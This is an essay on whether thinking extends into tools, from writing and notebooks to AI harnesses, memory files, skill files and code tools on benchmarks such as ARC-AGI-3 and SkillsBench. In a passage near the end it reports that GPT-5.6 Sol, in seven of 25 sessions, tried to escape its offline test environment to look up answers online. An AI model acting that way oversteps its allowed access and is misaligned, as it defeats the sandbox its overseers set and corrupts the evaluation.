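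| Sorting objects and explaining the grouping | People with English schooling, mainly in the explanations |
| Recalling a list that grew by one word at a time | Readers of Arabic, who memorized scripture in much this way |
| Explaining a board game to someone who couldn't see it | Readers of Vai, who wrote letters, and people with English schooling |
| Understanding a sentence spoken one syllable at a time | Readers of Vai |
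| Saying what was wrong with an ungrammatical Vai sentence | Readers of Vai |

Reading Vai did little or nothing to improve logic, sorting or ordinary memory. Any general advantage was associated with schooling, and it was largest when people had to explain their reasons, as teachers constantly ask pupils to do. Scribner and Cole concluded that literacy has no single effect on the mind. People get better at what they practice, and people who use different scripts practice different skills.

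The men chose for themselves whether to learn to read Vai, so this was not an experiment. Those who learned were probably more curious or ambitious than their neighbors. That should have made Vai readers score higher on every task, but they did not score higher on the general ones.

Goody had worked with Scribner and Cole on the papers of a Vai man who kept written rules and accounts for a religious association, and he did not think their survey refuted him. In *The Interface Between the Written and the Oral* (1987), he said his claim was about what happens when a society keeps texts for generations and argues over them. The Vai had letters and ledgers but no large body of scholarship, so a man who learned the script gained access to very little. This is a fair defense of his historical claim, but in making it Goody gives up the idea that learning to read, by itself, makes someone a more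 logical thinker.

The psychologist David Olson raised a different objection in *The World on Paper* (1994). He argued that school is where people learn to work with texts, so subtracting the effect of schooling removes most of what literacy does. He has a point, since hardly anyone learns to do long division or read a contract from the alphabet alone. But if so, the cause is years of guided practice with written material, and the script is only one part of that.

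Later research leaves little doubt that schooling itself raises scores on intelligence tests. Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob (2018) combined 42 data sets covering more than 600,000 people, choosing studies that could separate the effect of education from the tendency of able pupils to stay in school longer. An additional year raised scores by one to five points. It is less clear that the gain is general. Ritchie and other colleagues (2015) followed about 1,100 Scots who had taken an intelligence test at 11 and took others at around 70. The results best fitted the idea that education had improved particular skills, such as some kinds of memory and reasoning, rather than an underlying ability common to all of them. Scribner and Cole had found something similar in Liberia.

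### What is left of "the same brain"

People have changed genetically since writing began, but the changes seem small. Nothing in the skulls or DNA suggests that they could have produced the gain in what people can do, and the one relevant trend had nearly stopped before most of the aids to thought arrived. A baby from 3300 BCE, brought up today, would presumably learn to read and do long multiplication about as easily as her classmates. No one can run that test, but the Cherokee adoption of writing came close to it.

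An adult from 3300 BCE who had never seen a written mark, however, would lack the word area and the altered visual responses that six months to a few years of lessons produce in the brain, and she would do worse at the particular things that school trains. The first claim in the argument is therefore true of the brain people are born with, but not of the one they have by the time they can use a book.

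Comparing a person's performance with and without an aid can miss part of the gain from it. When someone multiplies 306 by 238 on paper and then in her head, the difference between the two attempts shows only what she loses without the paper. She still knows her times tables and the column method when she works in her head, and she learned both from written numerals.

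## Whether the gain belongs to the person or to the person with the tool

The woman who multiplies on paper needs both her schooling and the paper, so the ability could belong to her alone or to her together with the paper. Norman's two views allow for both possibilities, but some philosophers hold that the paper is literally part of her thinking.

### Otto's notebook

*The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) begins with the computer game Tetris, in which players rotate falling shapes to fit them into gaps. A player can imagine the rotation, which takes about a second, or press a button that rotates the shape on the screen, which takes about 0.3 seconds, including the time to choose the button. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit, not only to put it in place. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player with a brain implant that rotates the image as fast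 as the button does. They expect readers to count the implant's rotation as part of the player's thinking, and they ask why the button's rotation should count any less.

"The Extended Mind" proposed what is now called the parity principle. If something in the world does a job we would readily call thinking if it happened in the head, it is part of the thinking. The written steps of long multiplication would qualify under this principle.

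Clark and Chalmers go on to make the bolder claim that a person's beliefs can lie partly outside the body. A woman called Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address and walks there too. Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers say Otto also believed it before he looked it up, because his notebook does for him what memory does for her. They also imagine a twin of Otto, physically identical from the skin inward, who wrote down 51st Street by mistake. The twin walks to the wrong street, so in their view the two men have different beliefs although their brains are the same.

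Not everything that a person can look up counts as a belief. Clark and Chalmers list four features of Otto's case:

- He rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it might be relevant.
- He can get at the information without difficulty.
- He automatically accepts what he finds there.
- He consciously accepted the information at some point in the past, which is why it is in the notebook.

In "The Extended Mind" (1998), Clark and Chalmers aren't sure whether a person must have consciously endorsed information stored in an external aid for it to count as their belief, since people might acquire some beliefs without noticing. They treat whether such information counts as a belief as a matter of degree, and thought at the time that the internet would probably fail several of their criteria for most people.

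### Is the pencil thinking?

In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa say that Clark commits a "coupling-constitution fallacy" by inferring that a thing is part of a thinker's mind because it is closely connected to the thinker. They open the paper with a joke about this inference. Why did the pencil think that 2 + 2 = 4? Because it was coupled to the mathematician. Similarly, a nerve that makes a muscle contract is connected to the muscle but is not part of it.

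Adams and Aizawa argue that to decide what is part of a mind, we need to know what makes a process cognitive. They propose that a cognitive process must involve states with "non-derived content", meaning states that don't get their meaning from a social convention. Ink marks mean something only because people have agreed on it, whereas a thought about a tree needs no such agreement. Adams and Aizawa accept that a mind could logically extend beyond a brain but deny that this actually happens, as Piredda (2017) explains in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*, which defends the extended mind.

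Clark replied in *Supersizing the Mind* (2008) that nobody supposes the pencil thinks by itself, and that a single neuron doesn't think either but is still part of a mind. He also offered a counterexample to the rule about meaning. A person can solve a problem by picturing two overlapping circles. The overlap stands only by convention for the members that two sets share, yet picturing the circles is clearly thinking. Adams and Aizawa answer that the convention explains how circles on paper came to have this meaning, not how the mental image has it. People would have no mental images of cars if nobody had invented cars, but that doesn't make the meaning of those images a convention.

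The reply about the neuron seems to defeat the joke, but it doesn't show that the pencil is part of the mathematician's mind. To show that, Clark would need the account of cognition that Adams and Aizawa ask for, and they admit that psychology has no well-established one.

Some of Adams and Aizawa's evidence is also out of date. They argued that devices process information on different principles from brains, and pointed out that phones, cameras and DVD players couldn't handle language or recognize faces in varied conditions. Phones now do both. They may still do so differently from brains, but Adams and Aizawa can no longer infer this from what phones can't do.

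### Depending on a thing without including it

The philosopher Robert Rupert thinks a more modest theory explains the same facts. In *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition* (2004), he contrasts extended cognition with embedded cognition, in which all the thinking takes place inside the person but depends heavily on things outside. On this view, Otto believes only that the address is in his notebook, so he looks it up and then walks to the museum. Clark and Chalmers call this explanation needlessly complicated because it adds a step about the notebook to everything Otto does.

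Rupert also argues that notebooks and memories behave too differently to be the same kind of thing. People remember pairs of words better when they make up their own connection between the words, which psychologists call the generation effect. Writing the words and connections in a notebook won't produce this effect, because every entry is equally easy to read.

In *The Extended Mind* (2009), an essay that shares its title with the 1998 paper, Rowlands reports that the philosopher Michael Wheeler accused Rupert of assuming what he needed to prove. The generation effect matters only if the fine details of human memory decide what counts as remembering. Rowlands agrees but thinks the other side has the same problem, because Clark and Chalmers assume that only the broad role matters. Philosophers have disagreed about this for decades, and he sees a danger of stalemate. He adds that the extended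 view doesn't require the outside part to resemble the inside part. A page is useful to a person partly because it differs from her memory.

Rupert also challenges the last of Clark and Chalmers's four features, that Otto accepted the information in the past. If this is required, then events in Otto's head decide what belongs to his mind, which is close to the embedded view. If it is not required, then anyone with a telephone and a trusted directory service already believes millions of phone numbers. Philosophers call this problem "cognitive bloat". It seems to be the most serious difficulty for the claim about beliefs, but it is a much weaker objection to the claim that multiplying on paper takes place partly on paper.

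### Aids that other people can reach

Kim Sterelny, in *Minds: Extended or Scaffolded?* (2010), treats Otto as an extreme case of people's ordinary reliance on external support. People cook their food, which reduces the work of digestion, but nobody concludes that a saucepan is part of the digestive system. Sterelny regards most aids to thought as scaffolding of this kind. Many of the important ones, such as libraries and systems of measurement, serve whole communities and don't belong to any one person's mind.

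In an earlier paper (2004), Sterelny pointed out that other people can also reach external aids, and some of them have reasons to mislead. A sensible person therefore checks a public record in a way she seldom checks her own memory. Otto automatically accepts every entry in his notebook, so anyone who can write in it could deceive him.

Clark and Chalmers had answered a simpler version of this worry. They say that the possibility of a surgeon tampering with Inga's brain doesn't mean she has no beliefs. But forgery is much more common than brain surgery on an unwilling patient. The pilots in Hutchins's cockpit depend on the speed card as much as Otto depends on his notebook, but they don't trust it in the same way. They read their speeds aloud and check each other's markers, as Sterelny would expect.

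### When the aid is an AI

In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), Clark says it is basic human nature to build hybrid thinking systems, which draw freely on resources outside the body. He thinks people should judge the threats and promises of AI with this in mind.

A chatbot doesn't fit the 1998 conditions very well, though. Its users didn't write its answers, and they shouldn't accept them automatically, because it makes mistakes. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) therefore concludes that a language model used well is "consulted, not extended". Users who accept its answers automatically may come closer to meeting the conditions than careful users do.

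Some AI tools also act on their users. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2025), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, discuss a smart tennis racket that corrects a player's movements as she swings. The racket may feel like part of her arm. With an ordinary racket, that feeling is a sign that it responds only to her, but here it may mean that she hasn't noticed the corrections. Oliveira (2025), in *Rethinking Human-AI interactions through the maintainability*, proposes the further condition that people must remain able to judge whether such a tool still deserves their trust and to stop using it if it doesn't.

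A language model can also be in Otto's position, with a notebook of its own. Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025), in *ChatGPT, extended*, built a chatbot called Digital Andy to answer questions about Clark's philosophy. They left the weights of a GPT-3.5 model unchanged and gave it a store of 58 of his publications, nearly a million words. In one version, it works like this:

1. An app converts the user's question into a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning.
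2. It compares this list with similar lists for 7,931 paragraphs in the store and picks the 20 closest.
3. It puts those paragraphs and the question into a prompt, and the model writes an answer.

Although Clark is one of the three, they conclude that Digital Andy is not an extended system. One possible reason is that the model had already learned about Clark's work in training, so even without the store it could answer some questions reasonably well if told to imitate him. But they find it hard to see why this alone should matter. Someone who could multiply 777 by 999 in her head is still calculating on paper when she chooses to use paper.

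They base their verdict on another difference: Otto decides to open his notebook, whereas the app fetches the paragraphs and the model just receives them. This fits Clark's general view that a living organism stays at the center of extended thinking and is its most active part, a view that *Extended Cognition and the Internet* quotes and then challenges. Many newer AI agents decide when to open a file or run a search, so the objection about who opens the notebook would not apply to them.

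*The Library Theorem* (2026) takes a more generous view, describing a transformer with an indexed file store as a different cognitive system, rather than the same system with a tool, provided that the model actually consults the files. *Memory in the Loop* (2026) adds that a store must be fast to count as an agent's working memory. A store inside the agent's own program responds in about 100 microseconds and could qualify, but one across a network takes about a thousand times longer and is more like an outside service. Clark and Chalmers rejected slowness as an objection in the human case, because a woman whose damaged memory works slowly still believes what she eventually recalls. But they were discussing beliefs, and working memory may well have to be fast.

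### What remains when the tool is gone

Clark and Chalmers say that removing the external part of an extended system will lower its performance, just as removing part of the brain would. Rupert's theory predicts the same drop, so taking the tool away can't settle their dispute, though it can show what the person can still do without it.

In a 2016 essay for the magazine *Nautilus*, David Krakauer, who studies complex systems at the Santa Fe Institute, distinguishes between complementary and competitive aids. Practice with a complementary aid, such as an abacus or a map, leaves people better at the task even without it. A competitive aid, such as a calculator or satellite navigation, does the work for people and leaves them no better at it, or worse, once the aid is gone.

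To tell which kind an aid is, researchers need three scores on the same task:

- A is how well people do with the aid.
- U is how well the same people then do without it.
- C is how well similar people do, also without the aid, if they spent the same time learning some other way.

A − U is the part of the performance that depends on having the aid present. U − C is the effect of practice with the aid on the person, and Krakauer's labels depend only on this second difference. An aid can have a large A − U and still be complementary, as pencil and paper are for people who learn long multiplication.

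The abacus is the best-studied example. On the Japanese type, each column has one bead worth five and four beads worth one. Children in special courses first move real beads, then practise with only a mental image of them, often twitching their fingers as if the beads were there. Experts can add long lists of numbers this way very quickly. Michael Frank and David Barner studied such children in India for *Representing Exact Number Visually Using Mental Abacus* (2012). The children seemed to store the image column by column, and could hold only about three or four columns at once. Doing a verbal task at the same time hardly disturbed their calculations, though it did disturb those of untrained people, so the children had apparently learned to calculate with a picture instead of with number words.

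Children who choose such a course may already be good at arithmetic, so Barner, Frank and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 204 Indian schoolchildren, aged five to seven at the start, to abacus lessons or extra lessons in ordinary mathematics. After three years, the abacus group did better at arithmetic without an abacus, so U − C was positive. The training did not improve their working memory or other general abilities, and the children who started with better spatial memory gained more from it. Scribner and Cole found similarly narrow effects among readers of the Vai script.

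The evidence on calculators doesn't support Krakauer's label of "competitive". In 2003 Aimee Ellington combined 54 studies of calculators in schools and found that pupils who used them did no worse at mathematics, even in tests without them. Their teachers also taught them arithmetic, so whether an aid is competitive may depend less on the aid than on what people practise while they use it.

### Losing a skill and never learning it

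Three studies of AI tools have measured people's performance after taking the tool away. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) studied nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey, who practised mathematics with a plain chatbot, with one that gave hints instead of answers, or with neither. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers a coding task that required an unfamiliar software library, and let half use an AI assistant. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors in Poland before and after their clinics introduced an AI system that points out growths in the bowel.

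| Tool | Result with it | Result without it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 48% better on practice problems than students with no chatbot | 17% worse in the exam than students who never had one |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 127% better on practice problems | About the same in the exam |
| Coding assistant | Slightly faster, but possibly by chance | 50% on a quiz about the library, against 67% for the others |
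| Bowel-screening AI | Doctors found growths in 25.3% of patients | 22.4% of patients, against 28.4% before the AI arrived |

The students and programmers failed to learn a skill, rather than losing one they already had, because the tool did the work they would have learned from. The difference between the two chatbots supports this explanation, since the students who got hints still had to find the answers themselves. The students had only four practice sessions, and the chatbots used GPT-4, which got about half of the problems wrong. Newer models would not. The programmers took their quiz right after a single session, so nobody knows how long the difference would last.

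Only the Polish study concerns people who already had the skill, and it is the hardest to interpret. The study did not assign patients to the AI at random, and the clinics were busier after the AI was introduced. The doctors also found fewer growths with the AI than they had without it in the months before, which suggests the patients or the workload had changed. If so, some of the apparent loss of skill was not caused by the AI.

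Smaller studies have attracted more attention than their evidence justifies. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), an MIT study, 54 people wrote essays, but the claims about what happens when regular chatbot users must write unaided rest on nine of the participants.

Professional Go players study with programs that have been stronger than any human since about 2016, but they play their matches without them, so any gain in their match play is their own. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves from 1950 to 2021 and found that the quality of human decisions rose markedly after these programs appeared. The study compares periods and has no comparison group of players who never saw the programs, but it suggests that even a tool far better than its user can be complementary if the user studies its moves and then has to choose her own.

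### Scores and responsibility

None of these results depends on whether Otto's notebook is part of his mind. When a driver takes her eyesight test with glasses on, her license can require her to wear them while driving, and nobody has to decide whether glasses are part of the visual system. Any test of ability can work this way if the tester states which aids were present. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about AI, because an ability a model lacks by itself may appear once researchers add a harness or put the model among other agents.

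Responsibility is harder to settle, because someone has to bear the blame or the duty. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with a person's surroundings may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. If they are right, someone who changes the address in Otto's notebook has directly altered his beliefs, as the surgeon might alter Inga's, whereas on Rupert's view that person has only deceived him.

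Courts can sometimes avoid the question. In *Riley v. California* (2014), the US Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to search the phone of someone they arrest. Chief Justice John Roberts remarked that a visitor from Mars might think phones were part of human anatomy, but the Court based its ruling on how much private information phones hold.

The question of whether the gain belongs to the person or to the person with the tool is harder to avoid when the tool does some of the acting. If a player and her smart racket count as one agent, the shot is hers, but if the racket is a separate agent, its maker may share the blame when the ball hits a spectator. A similar question arises when one company trains a model and another adds the memory and tools. A regulator who thinks the assembled system acts has a reason to put the duties on the company that assembled it, while one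 who thinks the model acts has a reason to put them on the company that trained it. These regulators could disagree about which company must respond to a test result even if they agreed on every score.

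## Language models with fixed weights and added notes, skills and tools

Anyone with access to a language model can run the same weights with and without added memory and tools. Psychologists can't compare people this cleanly, because practice with an aid changes the person. Some tests on models have found very large gains, while others have found that the aid did nothing or made the model worse.

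### Norman's account applied to models

Zhou and colleagues, who apply Norman's account of artifacts to language models, sort the aids by the difficulty that each one deals with.

| Aid | The difficulty | How the task changes |
|---|---|---|
| Memory, such as files of notes | The model keeps nothing between sessions | It looks a fact up instead of having to recall it |
| Skill files | The model works out a long procedure afresh each time, and not always in the same way | It puts together steps that somebody has already tested |
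| Protocols | Requests to tools and other programs fail when the model words them freely | It fills in a fixed format |

A skill file is a set of written instructions, sometimes with ready-made programs, that a model can open when a task requires it. A protocol is an agreed format for requests. To book a meeting, for example, a model fills in a date and a time instead of writing a sentence that the calendar software might misread.

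The aids can also interfere with each other. Notes and instructions share one context window, so long notes leave less room for skill files. A fixed format lets many programs work together but limits the requests a model can send them.

Zhou and colleagues take only a practical point from Clark and Chalmers, that engineers choose where to draw the line between an agent and its surroundings and that this choice affects performance. They take no side on whether a file of notes is literally part of a mind. To test their thesis, researchers have to give a model the same tasks twice and change only its surroundings, which the review doesn't do.

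### GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a test of small puzzle games that come without instructions. The player has to find out by experiment what the controls do and how to win. The score compares the number of actions a player needs with the number that people needed. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that makes the test, tried the games on about 500 members of the public and says humans can solve all of them.

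In September 2026, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's newest model, on games it keeps unpublished. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model, with the same weights, scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

With the Standard harness, the model gets all the information it needs to solve a game, but it carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's private reasoning between requests, in a form ARC Prize can't read, and condenses long conversations. Under ARC Prize's testing policy, models can't run code or search the web unless ARC Prize says otherwise.

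ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six settings of reasoning effort, which control how much the model reasons before it acts:

| Effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
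| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The two famous figures come from different effort settings. The gap between the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter is 36 percentage points at maximum effort and 45 at high effort. Each score comes from a single run, so the small differences among the Provider Adapter scores are probably noise, but the gap between the harnesses is far too large to be. Astra scored higher with no reasoning effort on the Provider Adapter than with maximum effort on the Standard harness.

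The better results also cost about a third less at maximum effort and less than half as much at no effort. In the games that Astra solved with both harnesses, it used about half as many tokens with the Provider Adapter.

ARC Prize uses the lower figure to compare models from different companies, because the Standard harness gives them all the same simple interface. A score from the Provider Adapter partly reflects how well a company has built its memory features. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that news stories, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the Provider Adapter to the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scored with the Standard harness. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a large improvement over Sol.

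### What the Standard harness leaves out

Astra scored 62.7% with the help of its notes, for which it devised a shorthand. One note, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", lists, in order, three changes it planned to make to parts of a puzzle. ARC Prize had seen other models do something similar, but found Astra's notes unusually precise and compact.

Turing's human computer also leaves himself a note at the end of each step, but he loses no information because Turing assumes that the note is complete. Astra had to write its notes before it had worked out the rules of the game, so it often couldn't predict what would matter later.

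OpenAI had already found this problem with GPT-5.6 Sol. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded all of Sol's private reasoning after each action. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to reinterpret the game every turn. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

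OpenAI then kept the reasoning and summarized old messages instead of dropping them. On the 25 games that ARC Prize has published, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as many tokens. By OpenAI's estimate, the average human tester scored 48%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's later tests of Astra are consistent with this result. OpenAI reported the two changes together, so its result doesn't show how much each contributed.

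OpenAI also says that it trains its models with their earlier reasoning in view, so the Standard harness removes the earlier reasoning that the model has learned to rely on. Part of the 36-point gap may therefore come from testing the model in unfamiliar conditions rather than from the benefit of the aid itself.

### Notes carried from one problem to the next

In the ARC tests, the model's memory only has to last for one game. Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Cheatsheet*, tested notes that a model carries from one problem to the next:

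1. The model receives a problem along with its current cheat sheet, a page of methods and bits of program code.
2. It answers the problem.
3. The same model, with different instructions, judges whether its answer and method were any good, and rewrites the cheat sheet.

The model never sees the correct answers. In a second version, it looks up the three most similar earlier problems and revises the sheet before answering.

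The main models were GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both long out of date. The experiment is still useful because in one control the model had the same detailed instructions but its cheat sheet was always empty, which separates the effect of the notes from the effect of the instructions. The last column below gives the better result of the two versions, which slightly overstates the benefit of the notes.

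| Task and model | Simple prompt | Detailed instructions, empty sheet | Detailed instructions and notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24, GPT-4o | 10% | 19% | 99% |
| Game of 24, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12% | 10% | 14% |
| Mathematics contest 2020–24, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.7% | 30.1% | 40.6% |
| Mathematics contest 2020–24, GPT-4o | 9.8% | 24.1% | 24.8% |
| Engineering questions, GPT-4o | 53.2% | 51.6% | 51.2% |

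In the Game of 24, the player must combine four given numbers arithmetically, using each once, to make 24. The models had detailed instructions for writing and running programs, but GPT-4o still solved only 19% of the puzzles with an empty notes sheet. When it could keep notes, it found a short program that tries every combination, saved it, and reused it on nearly every later puzzle. Claude could also save notes and run programs, but these didn't help it because it kept doing the arithmetic by hand and never saved anything worth reusing.

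On the contest problems, Claude's score rose by 34 points, but 23 of those came from the instructions. GPT-4o's notes added less than one point. Suzgun and colleagues say that Claude's accuracy "more than doubled" on these exams once it kept notes. That is true of the total scores, but it overstates the effect of the notes.

Using notes also takes more computation. On the 30 problems of the 2024 contest, Claude averaged 370 tokens with the simple prompt and 1,831 with a growing cheat sheet. Extra computation alone doesn't seem to explain its better score, because having Claude answer three times and taking the most common answer did not raise the score.

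Some of the failures came from the notes. If a faulty method gets onto the sheet, the model may apply it to every similar problem afterwards, and it has no answer key to expose the mistake. GPT-4o's score on the engineering questions fell from 53.2% to 44.0% with the growing sheet. Sometimes a model wrote that the previous content was preserved instead of copying out its old notes, which lowered the quality of the notes over time.

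Keeping the full record of earlier problems and answers didn't work either. Claude got 26.7% on the 2024 contest with the full record, against 50.0% with the cheat sheet, and GPT-4o did worse with the full record than with none. Keeping more did help the model in the ARC results, because old reasoning about a game helps with the next move in that game, but the workings of a finished algebra problem mostly get in the way of a geometry problem.

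### Instructions from people and from models

Skill files can pass on what human specialists know, whereas a cheat sheet contains what the model has picked up for itself. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested such files on 87 tasks in fields such as finance, hydrology and computer security, most of which would take a human specialist between one and four hours. They ran 18 pairings of a model with a harness and gave each pairing three attempts per task, with and without the files. The files had to teach a method for a whole class of problems and couldn't contain the answer to the test problem.

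Skill files written by people raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every pairing improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points. The gain was largest in natural science, at 28.8 points, and smaller in software engineering (11.6) and mathematics (9.7). Li and colleagues think the gains in those two fields were smaller because models had already learned a lot about programming and mathematics in training. In one task, detecting intruders in a computer network, no attempts succeeded without the files and 81.5% succeeded with them.

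The average probably overstates how much skill files help with ordinary work, because the reviewers assembling the test rejected tasks on which the files made no measurable difference. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that the files lengthen the prompt, and they didn't compare the files with irrelevant text of the same length.

A typical skill file in public collections is about 1,200 tokens long, so it takes up little of the context window. The greater burden is probably the time a specialist spends writing it. Writing more doesn't help, since compact files raised success by 19 points and exhaustive documentation raised it by less than one.

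The models did badly when they had to write the files themselves. For three pairings, Li and colleagues had the model write its own skill files for a task first, then attempt it with only those files:

| Harness and model | Change with files by people | Change with files by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.7 | +18.2 points | −8.1 points |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | +19.7 points | −11.3 points |
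| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | +24.8 points | −11.5 points |

Some of these files contained confident mistakes. But the models also failed to find some of their own files, and writing the files took effort away from the task, so the losses don't measure only what the models know. GPT-4o also wrote its own successful notes on the Game of 24, but it did so after trying the puzzles, which may matter a great deal.

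Results from an earlier version of the test are still in circulation, such as the average loss of only 1.3 points that *SoK* (2026) gives for files written by models. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) warns that the set of tasks has changed between versions, and that some tasks with the same name now have different instructions. Scores from different versions therefore aren't directly comparable, and the smaller loss in the earlier version doesn't mean that newer models write worse files.

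Even files written by people slightly lowered scores on 13 of the 87 tasks, by at most 7.4 points. In these cases the file prescribed a needlessly heavy method, replaced a better approach the model would have taken on its own, or directed the model to software it couldn't get to work.

A model also has to choose the right file, which is easy when a folder contains little else. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) used 84 of the tasks and made this choice progressively harder. The researchers first told the agent to load all the right files, then let it decide whether and when to open them, and then mixed in misleading files from a collection of 34,000. Performance dropped substantially, although the right files were available at every stage.

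### Company harnesses against a generic one

Li and colleagues tested each of three models in its maker's harness and in OpenHands, a free harness that works with models from many companies. The first two columns of figures are success rates without skill files, and the last two are rates with them.

| Model | Company harness | OpenHands | Company harness, with files | OpenHands, with files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
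| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 42.1% | 61.2% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 33.8% | 60.8% | 52.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 51.5% | 66.5% | 67.3% |

Without skill files, the company harnesses had no consistent advantage, and GPT-5.5 did better in OpenHands. The files helped all three models more in the company harnesses than in OpenHands, by about seven extra points for Claude, six for Gemini and four for GPT-5.5. With the files, Claude and Gemini scored about eight points higher in the company harnesses than in OpenHands, while GPT-5.5 still scored slightly lower. A change of harness that adds 36 points on ARC-AGI-3 can therefore add almost nothing on other work. Anthropic or Google might tune its harness to use skill files well without making the model better at tasks that come without them.

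### Programs that a model writes for itself

A tool can do work that the model would otherwise have to do in text. *Opus 5通关ARC-AGI-3！Harness正在变成捆住模型的绳子* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes a test by the developer Jeremy Berman. He gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 a computer with no internet connection, a command for making moves in the ARC games, and a file recording what had happened so far. He didn't tell it to write any programs.

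Opus 5 wrote 269 programs, totalling nearly 12,700 lines of code. In all 25 published games it wrote a program to read the board, in 23 it wrote one to search for good moves, and in nine it built a working copy of the game to practise on. It scored 96.2%, compared with 30.2% in ARC Prize's official test. The whole run cost about $540. Writing programs first cost less than reasoning through every move, because a finished program can try thousands of moves for almost nothing.

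The two scores are not a controlled comparison. ARC Prize's figure comes from its unpublished games, while Berman's comes from the published ones. ARC Prize considers the published games harder, which would lower Berman's score, but anyone can study them, and they may have been in a model's training data. Berman also gave Opus 5 a complete record of the game along with the tools, so the record may account for some of the gain.

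GPT-5.6 Sol helps to separate memory from tools, because both OpenAI and Berman tested it on the published games:

| Surroundings | Tester | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Official harness | OpenAI | 13.3% |
| Reasoning kept and old messages summarized | OpenAI | 38.3% |
| A computer and a record of the game | Berman | 73.7% |

If the scoring was the same, better memory raised Sol's score by 25 points, and the computer raised it by perhaps another 35. The 35-point estimate is rough because OpenAI ran Sol at its maximum effort setting and Berman used a lower one.

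Berman's Sol also needed about three times as many actions as Opus 5. In seven of its 25 sessions, it tried to get out of the closed environment to look for answers online, which Opus 5 never did. Only a model that can run programs can attempt this.

Companies that sell or publish harnesses have announced similar scores. Strands Agents, which offers software for building agents, claims that Opus 5 reached 99.95% with Strands' own harness.

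ARC Prize used an outside harness called PRO-LONG to let Astra run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find its way, then added others to fight and to predict where the patrols would go, and checked its predictions against the game. ARC Prize attributes such results to the model and its tools together. Its human testers could not run code and had no scratch pad.

Tools that people design for one task may not work on others. The Decoder reports a test with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game for which researchers had built a harness by hand, and zero on an unfamiliar game. The harness evidently contained its builders' knowledge of the first game. Berman supplied no such knowledge, and Opus 5 had to work out what tools it needed for each new game. His result is therefore better evidence of the model's own ability, even though the model couldn't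 have achieved it without a computer.

### Whether stronger or weaker models gain more

The 18 pairings in SkillsBench can be sorted by how well they did without skill files. These are the average gains for each group of six:

| Success without skill files | Average gain | Share of failures that the files put right |
|---|---|---|
| Highest six (41% to 52%) | 13.4 points | 25% |
| Middle six (30% to 36%) | 19.2 points | 29% |
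| Lowest six (16% to 30%) | 17.2 points | 23% |

The middle group gained the most on both measures. The strongest pairings gained the fewest points, partly because they had fewer failures left to correct. But the weakest pairing, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite in OpenHands, had the most failures left and gained only 4.1 points. The groups are small, and results vary widely within them. Gemini 3.5 Flash began at 41.1% and gained 7.1 points, while GPT-5.5 in Codex began at 46.8% and gained 19.7.

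Small models benefited less from notes than large ones. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, fell from 16.7% to 13.3% on the 2024 mathematics contest when it used a cheat sheet with retrieval. Suzgun and colleagues think that small models solve too few problems to record good methods, and have trouble using the notes they do have. Giving them notes from larger models produced mixed results. However, a model's strength alone doesn't explain which models benefit, because o1 and DeepSeek R1, which were designed for reasoning, also gained little. Their solutions were too long and wordy to make good notes.

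On ARC-AGI-3, the Provider Adapter helped Astra more at lower effort settings, adding 62 points with no reasoning effort and 36 with the maximum. This is mostly because scores with the adapter were near 100% at every setting, so the settings with lower initial scores had more room to improve.

These results suggest that an aid helps a model only if the model is capable enough to use it, as one would expect from Norman's account, and still fails in ways the aid can correct.

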